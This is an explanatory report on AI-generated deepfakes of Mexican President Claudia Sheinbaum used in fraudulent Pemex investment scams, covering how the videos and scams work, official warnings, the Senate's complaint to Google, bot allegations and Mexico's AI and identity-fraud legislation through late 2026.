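# AI deepfakes of President Claudia Sheinbaum and Mexico's response to AI-enabled fraud

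## How the investment scam works and its first targets, 2023 to 2024

Claudia Sheinbaum, a former mayor of Mexico City, won the presidency in June 2024 as the candidate of Morena, the governing party, and took office that October. Since at least January 2024, scammers have circulated deepfakes in which she seems to invite the public into fraudulent investments, often in the name of Pemex, the state oil company. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. As president, Sheinbaum has denounced these videos mostly at the mañanera, the president's weekday morning press conference. At first, the official response was mostly such warnings. Article 403 Bis, a criminal offence written for the fraudulent use of official identity, followed only in November 2026.

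In 2023, before the fraud used Sheinbaum's image, scammers were already using the faces of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, her predecessor, and Carlos Slim, Mexico's richest businessman.

### How the videos are made

*The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers dozens of campaigns, some of them aimed at Mexico. In most cases, the scammers started with a genuine video of a well-known person rather than generating a whole video. They added AI-generated speech and used lip-syncing software to alter the speaker's mouth to fit the new words.

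The speech can come from voice cloning, in which a model uses recordings of a real voice to produce new sentences in that voice. The president speaks on camera every weekday, which provides plenty of recordings. Unit 42 found people trading deepfake services on forums and messaging channels, typically for $60 to $500 a video.

Some scammers fake the voice without altering the lips. The Mexican site Data Noticias examined an early YouTube advertisement that used real footage of López Obrador at the Dos Bocas refinery. The imitation voice starts when the camera is no longer on him, so his lips don't need to match it.

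Many of the fakes are crude. Chequeado's *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las desinformaciones del 2024* (2025) draws on 217 AI fakes that eleven fact-checking organisations detected in nine Latin American countries, including Mexico. The most common use was promoting scams, at 26.7%. Most of the scam videos had abrupt cuts, lips out of sync with the sound, or a synthetic voice that did not resemble the original. The sample may well under-represent convincing fakes, because it includes only those that fact-checkers caught. Both Sheinbaum and López Obrador remarked on how closely the scammers had copied their voices.

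### From the advertisement to the deposit

Victims usually see the video as a post or paid advertisement on a social network. In DFRLab's *Spanish-language ads amplify scams using audio deepfakes of public figures* (2024), Daniel Suárez Pérez analysed 27 pages that bought advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger between August 2023 and January 2024. Slim appeared in some of the advertisements, and Mexico was apparently one of the target countries. The scripts followed one pattern, claiming that leading politicians were secretly using an investment app, that a technology magnate was about to launch it in the viewer's country, and that AI gave new users a 95% chance of success. Suárez Pérez found the same sentences in the transcripts of videos for Spain, Ecuador and Peru, with the currency and the president's name changed.

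A link under the video leads to a website with a short form for a name and an email address or telephone number. Some of these sites imitate a newspaper or a government portal. In other Latin American cases that Chequeado collected, the link led to a Telegram group instead. The scammers want contact details at this stage because they do the selling by telephone.

A supposed adviser then calls and asks for a first payment to open the account. Both DFRLab and Unit 42 put it at about $250. The caller has the victim download an app with a dashboard that shows small profits, and presses for larger deposits. The scammers may even let the victim withdraw a little money to build trust. When the victim asks for the rest, the scammers demand a withdrawal fee or cite a tax problem, and they may eventually lock the account and keep the money.

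Unit 42 described this full sequence for Quantum AI, an international scheme that scammers promoted mainly with deepfakes of Elon Musk. The closest description for Mexico is Preisser Rentería's in *Guía para denunciar fraudes cibernéticos*, a guide from the Mexican organisation Impunidad Cero. In it, victims also start with small sums and see a false balance rise on the screen, then face excuses, unexpected commissions or an adviser who disappears. Some of the schemes are pyramids, in which the operators pay early investors with later investors' money until the scheme collapses.

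Condusef, the federal agency that protects users of financial services, focuses its advice on what people should do before making a first payment. In a leaflet on "easy" earnings, it tells them to distrust high returns advertised on social networks and any offer whose promoters do not explain where the gains come from. It also tells them to look the company up in SIPRES, the official register of financial service providers. Checking the register is the most useful of the three steps against a deepfake because it works no matter how convincing the video is.

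### The first targets

The forerunner of the Sheinbaum videos was a scam promoting a platform called Oil Profit. Its promoters used an imitation of López Obrador's voice in YouTube advertisements and Facebook posts, asked for at least 5,000 pesos and promised 65,000 pesos a month. They also made fake pages of the newspaper Milenio, with invented interviews in which Slim or the head of Pemex recommended the platform. The government denied all these claims at the mañanera of 30 August, almost certainly in 2023. Data Noticias reported that Elizabeth Vilchis, who presented a regular segment on false news at the mañanera, addressed her warning especially to Mexicans living abroad.

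In November 2023, scammers used AI to imitate Slim's face and voice in a video for an investment app that would supposedly earn users 21,000 pesos a day. The video circulated on social media, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Impersonates Carlos Slim in Investment Scam*, an entry in an incident database whose summaries are AI-written. Condusef warned the public that the video was a fraud. Preisser Rentería explains that the scammers wanted people to click on a link and hand over their money.

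A deepfake video of Sheinbaum followed in late January 2024, when she was the clear favourite in the presidential race. She appeared to present a "marvelous opportunity" to turn 4,000 pesos, then about $233, into an income of 100,000 pesos or more a month, and to promise that she would personally reveal the methods to anyone who clicked on the link below. The video spread on social media and messaging apps, according to OECD's *Claudia Sheinbaum warns of AI deepfake video used in investment scam*. Sheinbaum responded in a live Instagram broadcast on 24 January. Mexico News Daily's *Video circulating of Claudia Sheinbaum is apparently a ‘deepfake’* reports that she called the video a "complete fraud", acknowledged that the voice was hers, and said she had reported it to the social media companies.

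This may not have been the first fake of her. ABC Noticias' *Alerta Claudia Sheinbaum por video fraudulento* (2024) reports that she said a video with her voice and image had been circulating for several months, supposedly to sell shares in Pemex. Either the 4,000-peso video was older than that week's coverage suggested, or there were at least two videos.

A little arithmetic shows what was wrong with the offer. An income of 100,000 pesos a month on a stake of 4,000 is a return of 25 times the stake, or 2,500%, every month. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a saver would need 12 million pesos in the bank to draw that income. And if the method really multiplied money by 25 each month, an investor could put the proceeds back in:

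| End of month | Value of 4,000 pesos at 25 times a month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 62.5 million |
| 4 | 1.56 billion |
| 5 | 39 billion |
| 6 | 977 billion |

After half a year, the original $233 would be worth about $57 billion. Anyone with such a method could start with a small loan and would not need strangers' savings. However, $233 is a realistic first payment for a scam. It is close to the $250 that scammers ask for in the international schemes, which is consistent with a common template but does not prove one.

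In the same week, a similar deepfake video showed the entrepreneur Arturo Elías Ayub urging people to invest in an oil scheme that promised to double their money in 24 hours. He warned the public not to fall for it, according to OECD's *Deepfake video of Arturo Elías Ayub used in oil investment scam*, which dates the press reports to 25 to 27 January.

López Obrador, who was still president, showed a deepfake of himself at his morning press conference on 26 April 2024. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Mexican President Used in Pemex Investment Scam* dates most of the coverage to that day. The video's makers were using social networks to offer an investment in Pemex with an income of 50,000 pesos, and a refund if there were no results in the first week. "Isn't it just the same?" he asked in Spanish, Ahora Oaxaca reported. He also told viewers to look for a mouth that does not move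 with the sound.

Pemex suits the scam because it is a familiar, state-owned company, so an invitation from the president to invest in it sounds natural. No such investment exists. On 5 January 2026, Pemex said that it does not promote investments to the general public and that only specialised companies invest in it, through specific contracts (Pemex, 2026).

Another deepfake of López Obrador advertised a "Mexican Investment Society Project". Unit 42 traced the video file to a domain that also held fakes of Italy's prime minister and the head of the French oil company TotalEnergies. The researchers concluded from the shared hosting and similar methods that many of the campaigns probably came from a single group working across countries. They did not examine the January video of Sheinbaum, so its origin remains unknown.

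### Victims and losses

The main counts of fraud in Mexico do not separate deepfake scams from other fraud. The Consejo Ciudadano, a citizens' council that takes crime reports, received 8,503 reports of fraud from January to October 2023, 17% more than in the same months of 2022. Its reports of identity theft rose from 505 to 1,607. The council said deepfakes could push the number higher, but it did not count them.

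National figures are larger but no more specific. Preisser Rentería cites 8.1 million claims for financial fraud in 2023, 71% of them for online fraud, and a national crime survey estimate that victims leave about 97% of frauds unreported. Publimetro's *Fraude financiero cambia de víctima* (2026) reports more than 35,000 possible-fraud claims in five months. This count is probably so much lower because it covers only claims that reached Condusef itself, while the 8.1 million includes complaints to the banks. According to Condusef figures that IMCP (2026), the accountants' institute, passed on to its members, possible-fraud claims from January to May 2026 were 18% higher at banks and about 49% higher at smaller lenders than in the same months of 2025.

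Surveys capture some scams that victims never report. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) found that Mexicans now each receive 159 scam attempts a year, 84.9% more than in 2025, and estimated losses at 114.1 billion pesos, according to El Economista's *La inteligencia artificial dispara los intentos de estafa en México* (2026). Two months earlier, El Economista's *Un mexicano está expuesto a 86 fraudes digitales cada año* (2026) had reported 86 attempts and losses above 139 billion pesos, apparently from the previous survey. If the two surveys are comparable, attempts nearly doubled while losses fell by about 18%. GASA says AI makes personalised deception easier, but its totals cover every kind of scam and don't show what share involved deepfakes.

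There is even less evidence about the victims of any one video. In the Elías Ayub case, one machine-written summary in the OECD entry states that people lost money, while another, based on a different newspaper's report, mentions only the risk. Unit 42 estimated that each scam domain it tracked had drawn an average of 114,000 visits worldwide, but this figure does not measure how many visitors paid.

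### The response in 2024

Deceiving someone for unlawful gain was already a crime under the Federal Criminal Code, whatever tools the scammer used, but the authorities mostly responded by warning people. El Sol de México (2024) reported that on 10 July 2024 the welfare minister, Ariadna Montiel, issued an alert about AI-altered videos that invited beneficiaries of social programmes to invest. The scammers could expect these beneficiaries to trust a message from the government.

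The response also included pressure on the platforms. According to Energy Magazine, López Obrador complained in April that the fakes were profitable and so kept reappearing after people reported them, and he argued for putting prevention ahead of punishment. DFRLab similarly found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed many of the advertisements, but the pages' owners were still running paid campaigns.

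In January, Sheinbaum said only that she would file a criminal complaint "if it's necessary." Press accounts of her case and of the Slim, Elías Ayub and López Obrador cases mention no investigation or arrest. Finding a suspect would have been hard. The advertisers in the DFRLab study typed random characters where European rules required the payer's name, and registered their websites through a service that hides the owner.

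In November 2023 Miguel Torruco, a Morena deputy, proposed a bill to punish the criminal use of AI, including altered audio and video, with up to eight years in prison, according to La Razón's *Morena va por penar hasta con ocho años uso delictivo* (2023). By August 2024, Pablo Corona, the president of Mexico's internet industry association, counted 72 bills on AI in Congress, which had passed none of them.

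## Paid deepfake advertisements and the Senate's complaint to Google, 2025 to 2026

After Sheinbaum became president, her image gave scammers more authority to promote much the same offers. In mid-2025, a Facebook page called "Chicken Road 2.0" carried a deepfake of her promising up to 60,000 pesos to people who invested 5,000. The terms were close to those of Oil Profit, the scam that had used an imitation of López Obrador's voice.

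In late 2025, paid deepfake advertisements on YouTube led the Senate to complain to Google, YouTube's owner. A video posted on a Facebook page mainly reaches the page's followers and the people they share it with, but an advertiser can pay to show it to strangers chosen by location, age or interests. The platform charges a fee and labels the video as sponsored.

### The Senate's letter and Google's reply

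The YouTube advertisements used an AI imitation of Sheinbaum to promise earnings of up to 100,000 pesos a month and to offer supposed shares in Pemex. Sheinbaum had already denounced both offers in January 2024.

Senator Adán Augusto López Hernández chaired the Political Coordination Board, where the Senate's party leaders agree on its business. He responded with an extrañamiento, a formal letter of complaint that carries no penalty in itself. He addressed it to Hugo Martínez McNaught, Google México's head of government relations and public policy, and reproached the company for "allowing" the false messages on its platform. Riviera Maya News reports that he sent it on a Monday, most likely 8 December 2025.

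The letter described the advertisements as an organised campaign that put people's privacy, identity and money at risk, according to *Mexico Senate Rebukes Google Over AI Deepfake Ads Using President Sheinbaum*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. It argued that they were fraud and therefore not protected speech. This anticipated the objection that a legislature was pressing a company to take down political content. The argument is strong here because the advertisers were using a false identity to ask for money, but it would be much weaker against a parody made with the same software.

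The senators wanted a formal reply setting out further safeguards. Google México said it had promptly removed the advertisement and permanently suspended the advertiser, and that it was strengthening its systems for detecting deceptive advertising made with AI. Particle.news reported that the Senate was still waiting for a direct response after that statement, and it is unclear whether one came.

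Neither account of the letter mentions a complaint to prosecutors or a request for the advertiser's identity. Asking for the identity could have been useful, because paying for an advertisement leaves a record. The record may lead only to a stolen card or a shell company, but it gives investigators more information than an anonymous post does.

### The companies' defence

Julio César Vega Gómez, director general of the Mexican Internet Association, defended the companies in an interview with the newspaper 24 Horas. He said that internet companies neither generate nor promote these videos, which he attributed to organised crime seeking profit. Riviera Maya News quotes him as saying the videos had "nothing to do with the purposes of the companies" whose services carried them.

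He is right that Google did not make the videos, but it is harder to accept that the companies do not promote them, at least when the video is a paid advertisement. Google accepted money to show this one to people who had not asked for it. The bait was familiar by then, because Data Noticias had found the Oil Profit advertisements on YouTube too.

Google and Meta can reply that the advertiser deceives them too, and that they stop most such attempts. Both prohibit advertisements that misuse a public figure's image to defraud people. Google says in its safety report on advertising in 2025, *Informe de Seguridad de los Anuncios* (2026), that it blocked more than 99% of rule-breaking advertisements before anyone saw them. Its enforcement categories include misrepresentation, financial services and abuse of the advertising network.

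That percentage is less reassuring at Google's scale, since the largest category in the breakdown has more than 1.29 billion advertisements. If Google stopped 99.5% of a billion bad advertisements, five million would still run, and each could reach many viewers. Google can also count only the violations it eventually recognises, so a deepfake that its systems miss and nobody reports does not lower the percentage.

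Verifying an advertiser's identity could help when a platform fails to detect a deepfake from the video itself. Unverified names do little to deter scammers, who can enter random characters, as DFRLab's study showed, and give a different name after a suspension.

### Why the advertisements come back

In response, Google removed one advertisement and one advertiser from its own service. The scammers may still have the video file, the website behind the link and the people who phone the victims. They could open another advertising account or run the same video on Facebook.

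Replacing the video is cheap as well. At the prices Unit 42 found, one victim's first payment of about $250 would cover four of the cheapest deepfakes, and two payments would cover one of the most expensive. Scammers also pay for advertising space, websites and callers, but they press victims for larger sums later.

The wider operation may also lie outside Mexico. Unit 42 found campaigns aimed at countries including Canada, Turkey, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and its researchers thought a single group probably ran many of them. If so, closing an account that targets Mexicans leaves most of the group's business intact. Interpol has also warned that organised crime groups are using AI for investment fraud and identity theft, according to Riviera Maya News. The YouTube advertisements have no known link to the group that Unit 42 described.

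Claudia Del Pozo, founder of the Eon Institute, told 24 Horas that almost anyone can now set up an AI fraud without expertise. She noted that AI video generators restrict the use of famous people's faces. Such restrictions may do little against this scam, because the scammers mostly alter genuine footage instead of generating whole videos. Del Pozo did not expect the practice to disappear. She wanted audiences to be more critical, the media to help people tell real from false, and regulators to punish harmful uses properly.

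### Sheinbaum's warning and the use of Hugo Aguilar's image

Two days after the Senate's letter, probably on 10 December 2025, Sheinbaum warned at her mañanera about videos that cloned her voice and image to sell supposed government investments, including in Pemex. She said every video in which she or another official calls for investments is false and made with AI, and added, "Do not pay attention to them."

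Her rule is easier to apply than advice on spotting a fake because viewers do not have to judge the video's quality. In September, Mexico City's digital agency, ADIP, had told residents to look for artificial voices, blurry pixels, unnatural eyes and mouths, and inconsistent lighting, and to report attempted fraud to the city's cyber police. Such flaws would expose many of the crude fakes that Latin American fact-checkers collected in 2024, but they become less useful as signs of a fake as the software improves.

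Riviera Maya News reports that the scammers used the images of both Sheinbaum and Hugo Aguilar, the president of the Supreme Court. More detailed accounts of Aguilar's case describe fake profiles and do not mention a deepfake. According to El Cronista's *Hackean identidades de personajes de alto nivel en México*, Aguilar reported that people had used his picture on fake Facebook profiles to attempt fraud. Emmanuel Ruiz of the security company Check Point told the newspaper that criminal groups either steal an official's real account or create a profile that imitates the official or the institution.

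The court also warned about accounts impersonating its justices on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Particle.news' *Mexico's Supreme Court Warns of Fake Minister Accounts Used to Solicit Money* reports that the scammers sent private messages inviting people into WhatsApp groups, where they asked for deposits and collected personal data for non-existent social programmes. Aguilar said he had not authorised any requests for money. Two other justices, Lenia Batres and Giovanni Figueroa Mejía, urged people to report and block the accounts, and the court published a list of the genuine ones.

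All of this happened after Aguilar became the court's president in September 2025. The scam needs little technology, since a copied photograph is enough to make a false profile. Better screening of advertisements would not stop it, because the scammers approach people through private messages.

### Warnings from federal bodies

In a June 2025 alert, Condusef warned that criminals were using AI and the identities of public figures to make false advertisements credible, and were seeking personal data as well as money. They were also impersonating people who make online content about personal finance. Followers already look to these creators for advice on money, so they may find an investment tip from them more natural than one from the president.

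Pemex followed on 5 January 2026 with an alert that warned of false contracts with the company, jobs sold for advance payment and offers to speed up suppliers' paperwork for a commission, as well as investment fraud. The fraudsters used false social media profiles and AI videos that impersonated public servants. Pemex said that it does not recruit through private individuals or use intermediaries with its suppliers.

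Pemex asked people not to share the material and to send complaints to its accountability unit, the Unidad de Responsabilidades. Complaints may help the company spot a false recruiter or contract, but the unit cannot take down an advertisement on YouTube or Facebook. The alert did not tell people to report the videos to the platforms or to the police.

Sheinbaum defended a bill that she said was meant to combat fraud committed with AI-manipulated videos and images, according to GlobalMedia's *Rechaza Sheinbaum que reforma contra fraudes con IA sea una “ley antimemes”*. A separate copyright bill in 2026 addressed internet services' liability for what their users publish.

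## Political fakes, bots and the first AI bills, 2025 to August 2026

Some fakes of Sheinbaum do not ask viewers for money, so fraud law is poorly suited to them. In May 2025, an Instagram video used AI to announce a government operation that never took place. In November, a concert crowd saw an AI video that made light of the harassment she had experienced.

### The Rosarito and concert videos

An Instagram video claimed that Sheinbaum had ordered the demolition of "gringo walls" on the beaches of Rosarito, in Baja California, and "liberated" the beach for the people. It had more than 26,000 likes and 2,500 comments when El Sabueso, the fact-checking team of the Mexican site Animal Político, examined it at a reader's request. According to Mexico Daily Post's *False, Sheinbaum did not order the demolition of “gringo walls”*, the makers used AI to create a news anchor to present the story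 and scenes of Sheinbaum with soldiers on a beach.

El Sabueso's strongest evidence was that Rosarito's beaches have no walls, the presidential website had no such order, and Daniel Berehulak had taken the video's photograph of army trucks in Michoacán for The New York Times in 2023. A detection tool also gave one frame a 70% probability of being AI-generated, which would be weak evidence by itself.

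Many viewers may have liked Sheinbaum more because of the story, which showed her giving a beach back to the public. A fake can therefore mislead people without harming the reputation of the person in it.

The concert video, which was closer to an attack, showed an AI-generated Sheinbaum dancing with the man accused of harassing her. It played on the screens at a show by the singer Fidel Rueda in Jiquilpan, Michoacán. OECD's *AI-Generated Video Revictimizes Mexican President at Concert* (2025) lists press reports from 21 to 25 November. Rueda apologised publicly and said he had not authorised the video, and his production team accepted responsibility. Sheinbaum responded, "No to abuse, no to harassment." One of the entry's machine-written summaries mentions promises of legal reform but does not name a bill.

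The video demeaned her whether or not viewers believed the dance had happened. A "made with AI" label would have prevented much of the harm from the Rosarito video, but almost none of the harm from this one.

### The claim that bots manufacture trends

At her mañanera on 17 August 2026, Sheinbaum said that much false news spreads through money and robots. *¿Soberanía digital?* (Grande, 2026) reports that she described mobile phones that run almost by themselves with AI and keep publishing posts, while someone pays the social network to distribute them. Her example, according to Calibre800's *SE QUEJA SHEINBAUM DE LA DIFUSION DE NOTICIAS ‘FALSAS’ CON IA* (2026), was false news about the operation against Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, "El Mencho", the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel.

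On 24 August, Sheinbaum went further, saying that conservatives with money were using AI to manufacture trends and discredit governments, according to *Sheinbaum Accuses AI and ‘Bots’ of Creating False Trends Against Her Administration* (Monroy, 2026). She said that figures that seem to show millions of views really come from bots: "They are not people, they are robots." She wanted the government to spread truthful information and also wanted the platforms regulated.

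This combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that many of the accounts are automated, that someone is paying for the campaign, and that the criticism would not be trending without those accounts.

The government had begun presenting its evidence on 13 August, when Luisa María Alcalde showed lists from an analysis by the president's legal office, the Consejería Jurídica. Aristegui Noticias' *Luisa Alcalde acusa con listas presunta red digital contra la 4T* (2026) describes an alleged network of hundreds of thousands of accounts that amplified criticism of the government. Tribuna's *Denuncian red de críticas digitales* (2026) reports that the register lists more than 500,000 "anti-4T" profiles. The 4T, or Fourth Transformation, is the governing movement's name for its political project.

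A long list of hostile profiles does not show which of them are automated or who pays for them. The analysis also included well-known journalists and commentators, who are clearly not bots. Critics called it a blacklist of journalists, which Sheinbaum denied. Montes (2026) defended the analysis in *Aristegui, las “listas”, su desinformación, su incongruencia y su macartismo olvidado*, calling the complaints exaggerated and saying that the commentators were ignoring a real structure for amplifying lies. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, objected in *No corresponde al Estado mexicano el monitoreo y calificación de la conversación* that monitoring and grading public conversation is not the state's job.

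At the mañanera of 19 August, Carlos Augusto Jiménez, a specialist in digital interaction, explained how networks of "trollbots" and automated accounts produce daily waves of harassment against the president on X. The presentation named no accounts, according to *Así funcionan los ecosistemas en X que atacan a Sheinbaum* (Mendoza, 2026). This avoided another blacklist but made the claim harder for outsiders to check.

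The government could instead give its data to independent researchers, who could look for accounts that post around the clock, repeat the same text or were opened on the same day. The claim about payments to the platforms should be easier to test, because the platforms keep records of what they sell.

Some support came from outside the government. *Cuentas troll en X acosan a mujeres de izquierda* (Daen, 2026) reported on troll accounts that the news site SinEmbargo linked to the businessman Ricardo Salinas Pliego. The accounts published disinformation and mocked the bodies of left-wing women politicians, including Alcalde. Real people can run troll accounts, so the investigation is better evidence of organised abuse than of automation. None of this shows that the criticism would disappear without the bots, since bots can amplify opinions that real people hold.

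### Which legal test fits which fake

In the July newspaper column *IA*, Ealy Díaz (2026) called for a clear legal framework to punish the use of AI for extortion, fraud, impersonation, unlawful manipulation of content and digital violence. A single law could cover all of these, but it would need a separate test for each.

| Conduct | Example | What should decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A deepfake selling shares in Pemex | Whether someone deceived people for unlawful gain |
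| Sexual abuse | A fake nude of a classmate | Whether the person consented to the sexual image |
| Electoral deception | A fake video of a candidate withdrawing | Whether someone knowingly gave voters a false fact that could affect the vote |
| Criticism of the government | A hostile post or an obvious parody | Whether it does anything beyond expressing an opinion; if not, it should be lawful |

The Senate's argument to Google, that fraud is not protected speech, does not apply to the Rosarito video, which asked for no money and appeared outside a presidential campaign. A prompt correction seems a better remedy for it than a criminal charge. The concert video is harder to classify because it used harassment as entertainment but, as far as the reports show, was not sexually explicit.

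Automated accounts raise a different problem, because a bot can post a lawful opinion. Requiring campaigns to disclose who paid for the posts would reveal hidden sponsors without asking officials to judge the content.

### The Senate's general AI bill

In April 2026, after ten months of consultations with experts, the Senate presented a general bill on AI. It sorts infractions into minor, serious and very serious. As El Cronista reports, the gravest category includes:

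- using AI for cognitive, political or electoral manipulation "contrary to democratic principles";
- operating autonomous systems that can cause serious harm to people;
- developing tools designed mainly for fraud, extortion or impersonation.

The bill also addresses sexual deepfakes made without consent. It would prohibit practices that cause serious harm to women or girls, intentionally or as a foreseeable result of a system's design. A new National AI Authority would apply sanctions ranging from a public reprimand to fines, suspensions and the permanent closure of a platform or service.

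Closure is a serious threat to an established company, but much less so to an anonymous advertiser. The ban on fraud tools is also limited, because the investment scammers rely on voice cloning and lip-syncing, which have many honest uses. A developer could reasonably say that its software was not designed mainly for fraud.

The phrase "contrary to democratic principles" is the most worrying part for free speech. Almost every election campaign tries to influence voters, and the phrase does little to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The government has already described a network that includes well-known journalists as an operation against it. If the new authority were not independent, officials could apply the most serious category to their own critics. A narrower offence could require a fabricated statement or event, knowledge that it was false, and an attempt to mislead voters.

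El Cronista does not report that deepfakes of Sheinbaum prompted the bill. It remains a proposal, with no known vote in either chamber.

### The reform on intimate images

The Criminal Code reform on intimate images has progressed further. The Chamber of Deputies passed it by 455 votes to 0 on 29 April 2026 and sent it to the Senate (Cámara de Diputados, *Diario de los Debates*, 2026). The Senate had received it by 2 September (Figueroa, *Cárcel para los que usen IA para crear contenido íntimo*, 2026), and Senate committees were still studying it on 5 September (Rodríguez, *Senado analiza tipificar como delito el uso de imágenes íntimas con IA*, 2026). There is no known Senate vote since then, or publication in the DOF, the official gazette in which federal laws appear, so the reform is not law as far as the record shows.

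The reform covers images, video and audio with intimate sexual content in which an adult is identifiable or realistically represented. It would be a crime to share, publish or record this material, or to generate or edit it with AI or other digital software, without that person's consent. Making a fake nude could therefore be an offence even if its maker never showed it to anyone. The penalty would be four to eight years in prison and a fine of 400 to 1,000 times the daily UMA, the official unit Mexico uses to set fines.

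The rule is stricter for children. It would punish realistic sexual depictions of them "whether or not there is an identifiable real victim", in the wording El Cronista quotes. The same protection would cover people who cannot understand or resist the conduct.

Consent works well as a test here because the court does not have to decide whether anyone believed the image was real or whether its maker wanted money. The offence also requires sexual content, which excludes most political satire, although a sexual parody of a politician could qualify. The concert video probably would not, unless a court treated the dance as intimate sexual content.

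The reform's sponsor, Juan Luis Carrillo Soberanis of the Green Party, told the Chamber about students who had manipulated images of their classmates for sexual purposes and even sold them online. He did not present the reform as a response to deepfakes of the president, and he said the measures were not meant to censor free expression.

Deputies had been working on the subject well before the concert. Irma Juan Carlos, a Morena deputy, proposed a similar offence on 15 January 2025, according to a committee opinion from the Cámara de Diputados (2025). In March, Lilia Aguilar of the Labour Party proposed another, which covered creating, manipulating and distributing intimate AI content without consent (Cámara de Diputados, *Boletín No. 1029*, 2025).

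### The digital identity bill

Óscar Bautista Villegas, another Green Party deputy, took a much broader approach to consent. His bill, which he signed on 18 March 2026, would add a chapter on digital identity to the federal law on personal data held by private parties. The full text is in the Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2026).

The bill defines digital identity to include a person's face, voice, patterns of behaviour and any digital representation that simulates the person "totally or partially". Generating or using such a representation would require specific, verifiable consent, which a company could not obtain through silence or general terms and conditions. People could demand prompt deletion of a fake and compensation for the damage.

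Article 67 exempts free expression, artistic creation, academic research and public debate, but only if they do not involve "technological simulation of the digital identity". Since simulation is what the article prohibits, the exception allows almost nothing that the article would otherwise ban. It would protect a newspaper column about Sheinbaum, but not an obvious AI parody of her voice.

According to the bill's explanatory notes, satire stays protected unless it involves "comprehensive simulation", but the definition in the bill also covers partial simulation. A legislator who wanted to protect parody would need to put that protection in the law itself.

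The bill relies on the existing sanctions in the data law and sets no new prison term or fine. Simulating someone without consent would count as an aggravating circumstance. The authority would also consider intent, profit and the number of people affected. Companies whose systems can generate synthetic representations would have to assess significant risks in advance, make the content identifiable where technically possible and keep evidence of consent.

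These duties could help a victim deal with an identifiable company, but they would do less against the investment scammers, who already hide their names and break the law. Bautista's explanation focuses on dignity, consent and digital re-creations of the dead, not on fraud in the president's name. There is no known vote on the bill.

Bautista also proposed a new title on cybercrime for the Criminal Code. He argued that the existing chapter on computer crime leaves the creation and distribution of deepfakes unpunished. That claim is too broad, because the existing offence of fraud already covers the investment videos. His more useful argument is for penalties above two years, which many extradition treaties require. This could matter for scams run from abroad once investigators have a suspect. The bill is separate from the 403 Bis and copyright reforms.

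### Rules for the 2027 elections

No known Mexican rule was written specifically for deepfakes in the 2027 elections. On 7 September 2026, Sheinbaum said the authorities should set rules for dealing with bots and digital propaganda campaigns, according to Eje Central's *¿Quién mueve los bots en redes sociales?* (2026).

On the same day, SinEmbargo's *Red de manipulación electoral en Latinoamérica toca México* (2026) reported that analysts had warned that an electoral manipulation network linked to Fernando Cerimedo, a political consultant, has ties in Mexico and could promote disinformation before the 2027 vote. The warning was a forecast and did not prove that a campaign was already under way.

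A rule for the elections would have to work quickly. If a fake video of a candidate withdrawing appeared the night before the vote, a conviction months later would not help the people it had misled. Election officials would need a way to correct it publicly within hours, and candidates would need a quick appeal against any order to remove genuine criticism.

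## The law against the fraudulent use of official identity, September to December 2026

The Senate passed the 403 Bis reform on 30 September 2026, the Chamber of Deputies passed it on 21 October, and the government published it in the official gazette (DOF) on 13 November. Most of the decree deals with pirated works and counterfeit brands, but its nickname, Ley Antimemes, comes from Article 403 Bis, which it adds to the industrial property law. The article makes it a crime to use official identity at commercial scale to deceive people.

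### From Sheinbaum's bill to the official gazette

The reform began as a bill from Sheinbaum, according to *Diputados aprueban reformas para proteger la propiedad intelectual y combatir la piratería* (Terrazas, 2026). It was meant to strengthen the criminal law on intellectual property and bring it into line with Mexico's international commitments. It is unclear whether her bill contained Article 403 Bis or senators added it later. Senate committees amended the article around 23 September, so it was in the draft by then.

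The Senate committees adjusted the text to rule out "alleged censorship", according to Robles de la Rosa (2026) in *Avanza castigo de hasta 10 años por piratería en tianguis*. Gómez (2026) also reported the adjustment in *Avanza reforma contra piratería en comisiones del Senado; ajustan ‘ley antimemes’*.

In the Spanish text of the final article, the words for "with the intention of committing an unlawful act" interrupt the phrase "error or deception about the official origin" of a communication. The sentence reads more naturally without them, so senators may well have inserted them late. If so, the change was important, because without the requirement of unlawful intent, a person could have committed the offence just by misleading people about whether a notice was official.

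The committees may also have reduced the penalty, but the evidence for this is weaker. On 23 September, ejecentral's *Ley Antimemes* (2026) reported prison terms of up to seven years, while the final article sets a maximum of five. However, other offences in the same decree carry seven years, so the reported figure may never have applied to Article 403 Bis.

The Senate passed the reform by 72 votes to 34, approving the bill as a whole and its individual articles on the same day, according to Izquierdo's *“Ley Antimemes” es aprobada en lo general en el Senado* (2026). The Justice Committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved it by 23 votes to 10, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Comisión de Justicia en San Lázaro aprueba iniciativa para Ley Federal*.

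The full Chamber then approved it in general by 312 votes to 119. Morena and its allies, the Green Party and the Labour Party, voted in favour. The opposition National Action Party (PAN), Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and Citizens' Movement (MC) voted against. Deputies brought memes and cartoons to the podium during the debate, according to Arellano's *Cámara de Diputados aprobó en lo general la llamada Ley Antimemes* (2026).

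Deputies also proposed changes to 31 articles, including 403 Bis. Some of the proposals came from Morena itself. The Chamber approved the articles unchanged by 281 votes to 87, Terrazas reported, so the bill did not have to return to the Senate.

The government published the decree in the DOF's evening edition on Friday 13 November, according to Cuarto Poder's *Ley Antimemes entra en vigor*. By the next day, El Financiero (2026) was reporting that it was in force.

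### The copyright reform with the same nickname

The press also used "Ley Antimemes" for the copyright reform, a separate bill. The Chamber passed that bill on 7 October by 325 votes to 114, with one abstention. It would amend the Federal Copyright Law to make internet services responsible for infringements by their users. Article 403 Bis applies to the person who uses official identity to deceive.

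The two are easy to confuse because the 403 Bis decree also changes the copyright offences in the Federal Criminal Code. Plaza de Armas' *Publican 'Ley antimemes' en Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2026) lists prison terms of three to seven years for selling the education ministry's free textbooks and for dealing in devices that decode encrypted satellite signals. Neither offence concerns memes, and the decree published in November does not amend the Federal Copyright Law.

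The copyright reform is poorly suited to fighting investment deepfakes because copying footage without permission is a different wrong from impersonating the president. A scam video made from a broadcaster's recording might infringe the broadcaster's copyright, while a wholly generated one might not, even if both deceive viewers in the same way.

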